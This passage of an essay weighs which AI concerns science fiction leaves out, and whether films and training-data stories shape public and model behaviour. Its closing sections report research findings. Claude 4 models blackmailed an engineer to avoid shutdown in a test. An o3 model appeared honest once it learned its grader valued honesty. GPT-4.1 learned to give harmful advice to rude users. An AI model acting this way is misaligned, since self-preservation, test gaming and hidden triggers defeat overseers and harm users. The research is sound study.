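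*Elysium* (2013) is the strongest counterexample to Noessel's claim about equitable benefits. The rich live on a space station where machines can cure almost any disease, while the poor live on a ruined Earth under robot police. The hero gets a fatal dose of radiation in an accident at the factory where he helps build the robots. He and his allies later change the station's computer records so that everyone on Earth counts as a citizen, and the computer sends medical ships to treat them.

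The plot of *Elysium* depends on whom the automated systems serve, and the film ends with their benefits being redistributed. If any robot uprising can match the demand for alignment, *Elysium* should match the demand to share AI's benefits, even though one could object that the poor mainly lack medicine, not AI. The film offers little as policy, since it ends before anybody has to pay for the treatment or maintain the machines.

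The list of shows that *Untold AI* published does not include *Humans* (2015–2018), a British-American series that was on television when Noessel compiled the list. In the series, families and businesses buy humanlike robots called synths. Mattie, a teenager, has stopped trying at school because any synth would be able to do a doctor's job by the time she could qualify as one. In the second series, her father loses his job to a synth. Mattie's case is unusually close to the pattern in the Burning Glass report because no employer ever dismisses her.

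In July 2026, the science fiction research journal *SFRA Review* published Graham's essay on the same subject, *Work in the Future*. Graham asks how people will become experts if AI does the entry-level work they used to learn from. Her examples are mostly short films, and none is in Noessel's survey. In *The Chef* (2021), an old cook trains a humanoid robot and grows fond of it. Protesters who want their jobs back, including the cook's human assistant, then destroy it. In *Seniors 3000* (2022), an office worker whose boss has forced her out turns into a cyborg printer. The boss then offers the French government a workforce of converted pensioners who require no payroll taxes or paid holidays.

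Frederik Pohl's book *Midas World* (1983) extends the displacement of humans by robots to politics. A human congressman running against a robot is sure that voters will always want a human touch, but he fails to notice that many of the voters are now robots.

These stories show people losing their work and sometimes fighting back, but hardly anyone in them tries to manage the change. Graham turns from fiction to policy to consider remedies such as a required share of human labour or a universal basic income, and she warns that special interests or a lack of money could defeat them. Stories in which machines take jobs are easy to find, so Noessel was right that labour is missing only if his imperative is read strictly, as a call for stories about managing the change.

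### Who pays when a machine does harm

Liability law decides who must pay for the damage an AI does: its maker, its owner or the person using it. The research priorities attached to the Future of Life Institute's open letter, one of the manifestos Noessel used, show why this is difficult. If self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 deaths a year on American roads, the manufacturers might still face 20,000 lawsuits over the remaining deaths. Companies may keep a life-saving product off the market if the law is too harsh, but they have less reason to fix its faults if the law is too lenient.

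*I, Robot*, another film in the survey, touches on the subject. A robot kills its designer at the designer's request and goes free because the law defines murder as one human killing another. The film doesn't address whether the manufacturer owes the designer's family anything, which a real lawyer would ask next.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive addresses part of the problem by treating software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to bring it into national law. An injured person will need to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, a court may presume the defect or the causal link, a rule that a film about an AI trial could use to create suspense.

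### War and the police

Humanitarian law limits what armed forces may do in war. It requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, and it forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Noessel counts a ban on autonomous weapons as covered, which is reasonable, because a film about killer robots is an argument for banning them. But humanitarian law also raises the questions of whether an autonomous weapon can make these judgments if an army does use one, and which human is responsible for its mistakes.

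*Stealth* (2005), also in the survey, comes close to telling this story. Human pilots call off a strike on nuclear warheads because the radioactive debris would harm civilians, but their autonomous wingman attacks anyway. They disagree over the kind of judgment the law requires, though the film soon returns to aerial combat.

"Fair criminal justice" covers how the police, courts and prisons may use AI. It is broader than one defendant's right to appeal, because a rule can be unfair to thousands of people who never go to court. For example, a city might send patrols wherever a program predicts crime. The patrols would record more offences in those areas, which would make the program's next prediction look correct.

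Noessel's verdict that fiction leaves this out is hard to defend. In *Elysium*, an automated parole officer estimates a 78.3% chance that the hero will return to crime, extends his parole and offers to let him talk to a human, but he is too frightened to accept. The scene lasts only a couple of minutes, but it includes a risk score, a punishment and a right of review. *Psycho-Pass* centers on police who act on a system's measurement of how likely each person is to commit a crime.

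Noessel excluded *Minority Report*, the best-known film about arresting people before they offend, because its predictions come from clairvoyant humans rather than software. By that standard, *Psycho-Pass* may not qualify either, because its system turns out to run on a network of human brains.

### Measuring the danger

A metric is a number that people can track over time, such as the share of known security flaws that a model exploits in a test. To evaluate risk, people also have to judge who will use the system, what could go wrong and how bad it would be. A model that can exploit most of the flaws may pose little risk on an isolated computer but a serious risk if anybody can use it unsupervised.

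*RoboCop* has a scene that shows how not to evaluate risk. Executives demonstrate a police robot, ED-209, in their boardroom with live ammunition, and ask an employee to point a gun at it. He drops the gun as ordered, but the robot fails to register this and shoots him dead. The head of the company complains about the interest payments that a delay will cost. By Noessel's looser standard, this scene would match the demands for risk evaluation, reliability and perhaps liability, although no one present seems worried about a lawsuit.

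Metrics are harder to find on screen. The only demand in the fourth group that Noessel counts as matched is to watch for malicious AI and for "instrumental convergence", the tendency of systems with different goals to seek the same means, such as money or protection from being switched off. He credits *Person of Interest* with illustrating it. But people watching for a malicious system may notice it only once it has begun to act. The metrics Noessel found missing would let them spot a dangerous trend earlier, while there was still time to stop or change the system.

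The evaluation group METR introduced a metric of this kind in 2025. Its researchers timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then estimated the task length at which an AI model's success rate fell to one half. By this measure, the length of tasks that leading models could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A steady trend gives governments and companies some idea of what to prepare for, but it doesn't show which abilities are dangerous, and the tasks were tidier than most real work.

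Noessel's imperative also covers AI's effects on society, which may be even harder to measure. According to the Future of Life Institute's research priorities, income per head might be a poor guide to how people are faring in a heavily automated economy. The American job figures have a similar weakness, because openings in exposed fields can rise while fewer people work in them. A government that tracked only openings might miss the decline.

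A capability test can also mislead if the system behaves differently when tested. In the study by Højmark and colleagues, anyone who tested the late version of o3 only after it had learned that its grader valued honesty would have concluded that it was honest.

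## Why does fiction leave these concerns out, and does it matter?

Noessel attributes the gaps mostly to the demands of drama. Much of the manifestos' advice is not "cinegenic", his word for material that works well on screen. Building an AI takes long, repetitive work with many false starts, and the result often looks wrong until just before it is finished. Film-makers compress this work into a montage, if they show it at all.

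Prevention is hard to film because nothing happens when it works. A film in which engineers correct Skynet's goals before switching it on would have no war and little conflict to resolve at the end. Writers show the disaster instead, so their characters deal with risks that somebody has already failed to manage.

Noessel was less sure about monitoring. He first wrote that he had "no idea" why it was missing, since it should be easy to add AI to the proven formulas of police and courtroom dramas. Later in the same post he suggested that a writer has to explain both the AI and the monitor, which slows the story down. He expected stories about monitoring to appear only once screen AIs follow settled conventions.

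These guesses are plausible, but Noessel did not interview writers or producers to check them, and stories about other technologies have overcome the same obstacles. In the 2019 miniseries *Chernobyl*, officials take comfort from a radiation reading of 3.6 roentgens, until a scientist points out that their meters cannot show a higher number. The scene explains a failure of monitoring in a few lines. Much of the final episode is a trial at which the same scientist explains why the reactor exploded. Viewers had a reason to sit through the physics because they knew the disaster had happened, whereas a writer who invents an AI accident has to hold their interest in some other way.

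Noessel thought writers could get round these problems, and he offered story ideas for each group of imperatives. In one, five ships carry colonists to a distant star, each run by an AI that its crew has shaped differently. Four crews die because they failed to manage one of the risks, while the slowest and most cautious ship survives. The story can dramatize prevention because it shows the audience what happens without it. In another idea, which borrows from noir, a detective who distrusts technology investigates misbehaving AIs for worried clients, then struggles with his most lucrative case because the client is itself a general AI. Audiences already know what a detective does, so the writer has much less to explain.

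Noessel also blamed a lack of knowledge. In *Electric Dreams* (1984), a home computer comes to life after its owner pours champagne on it. He argued that viewers who know little about AI may find this as plausible as an AI that tricks people into helping it escape. Producers choose scripts they expect to work, so even one who knows better has little reason to reject a silly idea, and the resulting film leaves the next audience no better informed. Noessel thought the main solution was to educate audiences. Familiarity with AI may not be enough, though. Many viewers had used chatbots for years by the time *Mercy* came out, yet its AI judge still develops a conscience.

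### An accurate cultural narrative

Noessel's fifth group of imperatives is about this lack of public understanding. All four imperatives in it are untold: avoid overhyping AI, raise AI literacy in general, raise it among legislators in particular, and have researchers work with legislators. The first is meant to prevent another "AI winter", a period when disappointed funders withdraw their money. Noessel dates the earlier ones to 1974–80 and 1987–93.

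Noessel thought a misled public might become complacent, which would make people easy victims for dishonest companies or hostile AIs. Or people might become so frightened that they try to stop all AI development and lose its benefits. Misinformed legislators worried him most, because they can hold back useful work or encourage exactly the wrong thing.

Noessel pointed out that these imperatives concern how people tell stories, whatever the stories are about. A film about a lawsuit would meet the demand for liability law. A film about a love affair could improve AI literacy, as long as the AI in it behaved believably. The group's score of zero out of four is therefore less damning than it looks, because none of Noessel's takeaways covered how responsibly writers tell a story.

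Still, one of Noessel's ideas turns the subject into a plot. A politician campaigns against AI in the style of the Red Scare and destroys its public funding. Corporate and military projects then grow in secret until their AI takes over.

The short film *Writing Doom* (2024), by Suzy Shepherd, is even more directly about how people tell these stories. Its characters are television writers who have to make a superintelligent AI the villain of their next season. A newcomer who has studied machine learning has to answer the others' objections, such as why the AI would want to hurt anybody and why people couldn't just switch it off. Shepherd can explain these ideas in dialogue because her characters need them explained. Most of the explanation concerns alignment and control, which Noessel already counted as present in fiction. The film does what he wanted stories on those subjects to do, but it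 covers little of his untold list except perhaps AI literacy.

*Writing Doom* won a contest held by the Future of Life Institute, the source of several of Noessel's manifestos. The institute has its own reasons for wanting new stories, and in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures programme, recalls that every early article about its work on AI risk "had a Terminator in it". The institute also backed a competition for television scripts. The first winner is about a once-in-a-generation murder that shakes a town where AI serves all the residents equally. Though still only a script, it deals with equitable benefits, one of Noessel's untold imperatives, and the murder provides the conflict that a well-run AI would not.

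### Do films change what people think?

In *Untold AI*, Noessel justifies the project by arguing that science fiction shapes what the public expects of AI, and that these expectations affect people's attitudes, conversations, behaviour at work and votes. He cites no evidence for this argument.

Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, tested part of the claim by interviewing 60 undergraduates in Budapest, aged 19 to 23. They interviewed 30 in 2021–22, before the release of ChatGPT, and another 30 in 2024–25. They excluded students of science and engineering and anyone working in IT. Only 15 of the 60 said they liked science fiction. The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, however unlikely. They asked separately what the student expected to happen. Asking both questions matters because a person can picture a robot war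 in detail without expecting one.

The students easily described bad futures, with robot uprisings, machine dictatorships and people who have nothing left to do. About a third used a film as shorthand for a whole scenario, and one answered, "Like the Matrix!" They mostly described good futures briefly and vaguely, mentioning better healthcare, safer countries or robots that wash the dishes. They drew on few films for these, only *Star Wars*, *Her* and, more surprisingly, *Elysium*, presumably because of its healing machines. More than half of the students said the bad future was easier to imagine. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "imagination gap" and want more detailed visions of good societies, whereas Chubb and colleagues put more weight on realism.

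Fifty of the 60 students mentioned science fiction without prompting. Eight said it had not influenced them, but seven of those eight brought it up anyway. Only two thought it highly realistic, and six thought it entirely unrealistic. Most believed films exaggerate a real problem, and typically placed the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. A few had become more positive about AI because they found the films so one-sided.

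The interviews support the first step in Noessel's argument, that films supply the images people use, even people who have never seen the film in question. The later steps get much less support, because Vicsek and Pinter did not measure votes or opinions on particular policies, and their sample was small, young and from one city. The interviews also cannot show that films made the good futures vague, since happiness may simply be harder to describe than war.

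The gap they found also differs from Noessel's: their students lacked detailed ideas of good futures, while he complained that stories about good and bad AI leave out how the AI got that way. A student who can describe Skynet's war may have no idea who could have prevented it. The interviewers also did not set out to ask about matters such as who should pay when a robot injures somebody, so the study cannot show whether people think less about liability because films leave it out.

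The students in the second wave relied less on films and more on their own use of AI, and they talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions. Noessel's untold list includes the management of disrupted labour markets, so people may start to worry about a neglected subject without a film to prompt them. But the news had also changed between the two waves, and may have had as much effect as the students' own experience.

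*A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (Pintér, 2026), a Hungarian review of the research by the co-author of the Budapest study, describes a 2015 survey by Liang and Lee. They asked a representative sample of 1,541 Americans how often they watched science fiction and how much they feared autonomous robots and AI. About 26% reported moderate or high fear. People who watched more science fiction tended to be more afraid, even after the researchers allowed for demographic differences. The link was moderate and could run in either direction, since anxious people may be drawn to frightening films.

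In a survey of 1,000 Americans by Young and Carpenter, also in Pintér's review, people who consumed more science fiction were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons. Opposition was more common among viewers of frightening franchises such as *The Terminator* than among viewers of utopian ones such as *Star Trek*. A ban on these weapons is one of the few specific policies that Noessel counted as covered by fiction, so the result is roughly what we would expect if he were right. However, Brewer and colleagues found that watching science fiction did not by itself predict support for AI. Fans who followed technology news were more supportive, and fans who often discussed technology with other people were less supportive.

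### Forecast or metaphor?

The media researcher Jenny Kitzinger disputes the idea that science fiction frightens people out of thinking clearly, though her evidence concerns biotechnology and nanotechnology, not AI. *Science fiction fears?*, which she wrote with Hughes, begins with headlines such as "Nano Robocop threat" and policymakers' concern about them. According to Pintér, the two researchers held 20 focus groups in Britain and 45 follow-up interviews. People often mentioned fiction, but jokingly, ironically or critically, to illustrate a point they already wanted to make. The Budapest students treated films in much the same way.

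In 2010 Kitzinger called science fiction an "alibi", arguing that scientists who blame films for the public's fears can brush those fears aside without answering them. Noessel's fifth group is open to this criticism. He imagined a hostile public as a "Luddite mob" misled by bad stories, but someone who has read the manifestos carefully could also want to stop AI development. Vicsek and Pinter raise the related problem that people may dismiss a real danger because it sounds like a film plot.

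Isabella Hermann, who studies science fiction and AI, objects to judging fictional AI by its accuracy. In a 2023 article that Pintér summarises, she argues that AI in fiction is mainly a dramatic device and a metaphor for human and social troubles, and that it is a mistake to read it as prediction. In *Blade Runner*, for example, a company makes artificial people called replicants as slaves, and the film is about who counts as a person. A correct account of how the company trained the replicants would not help viewers decide that.

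Hermann thinks the public often confuses fictional AI with real AI, a point on which she and Kitzinger disagree. She also thinks that fictional humanoid and self-aware machines distract people from surveillance, biased systems and the exploitation of workers. She shares much of Noessel's worry, but her argument is more about how people interpret films than about how writers should make them.

In *Untold AI*, Noessel says he wants the makers of science fiction to take their influence on opinion more seriously, and denies that he wants to turn the genre from entertainment into "propaganda". This is a fair answer to anyone who fears that he would dictate plots, and his own story ideas are hardly didactic. It does not answer Hermann, because Noessel later ranked shows by how closely they follow the manifestos, and a good metaphor could easily score poorly. The conflict is smaller in practice,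 though, since *Metropolis*, an allegory about class, made his top ten.

### Stories in the training data

There is now another reason to care about these stories, one Noessel did not give in 2018. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, including novels, plot summaries and arguments about films. If much of this text shows AIs lying and seizing power, a model may learn to predict such behaviour from an AI, and then produce it when acting as one.

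Researchers at Anthropic think this helps to explain why their Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down in a fictional test scenario (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026, *Teaching Claude Why*). Safety training had mostly covered ordinary chat, not situations in which the model uses tools and acts for itself. The researchers hypothesize that the model treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it expected AIs to do, which it had "most likely" learned from science fiction. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

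They did not check this by removing science fiction from the training data, but they did train a model on stories about well-behaved AIs, together with documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In experiments, adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced blackmail and other misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

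These stories explain why the AI acts as it does, which Noessel found missing from characters like BB-8. An experiment by Kutasov and colleagues, which used example responses instead of stories, also suggests that reasons matter. Examples in which the model only declined to misbehave reduced misconduct from 22% to 15%, while examples in which it also reasoned about its values reduced it to about 3%.

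Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) found a less encouraging result for fiction in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained small language models from scratch on different mixtures of text, then gave them thousands of dilemmas, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. They had written training documents to match some of the dilemmas but not others.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, matched dilemmas | Misaligned choices, other dilemmas |
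|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

The text about AI that a model is trained on clearly affects its choices in this kind of test. But the text that Tice and colleagues removed included much besides fiction, so science fiction may account for only part of the improvement. Expert warnings like those in Noessel's manifestos also describe misbehaving AIs. On this evidence, writers need not avoid the subject, since the added documents about misaligned AIs did only modest harm. Many of the helpful documents even showed an AI considering a harmful action and deciding against it.

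Tice and colleagues also tried fiction by itself. They used public-domain novels rewritten to include a kindly AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, and about 29,000 other stories with a similarly virtuous character. Both sets were much less effective than the documents. The researchers suggest that the documents were closer to the test questions, and that long stories spend most of their words on plot and setting. The virtuous character was also often not the main one. Anthropic's stories may have worked better because they concentrate on the AI's reasoning, though the models and tests were also different.

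This research supports Noessel's complaint about robots that are good or evil for no stated reason. But it concerns how characters behave, so it isn't a reason to make more films about liability law or labour markets.

Fictional characters may not have to be AIs to influence a model. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 very short stories about humans. In 100 of them, a helpful character responds to an insult by slipping harmful advice into a friendly answer. The model then gave harmful advice in 16% of test conversations in which the user insulted it, and in none where the user stayed polite. A version trained without those 100 stories did so in 0.9% of the rude conversations. In other tests, the model picked up habits more readily from helpful characters than from dismissive ones, apparently because the helpful ones were more like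 the model. If the same is true of ordinary fiction, a helpful human character who secretly harms rude people could be a worse influence than an openly hostile machine like the Terminator. But ordinary fiction is much more varied than these 6,000 stories, which all have the same two roles, a person who wants advice and a knowledgeable helper who gives it.
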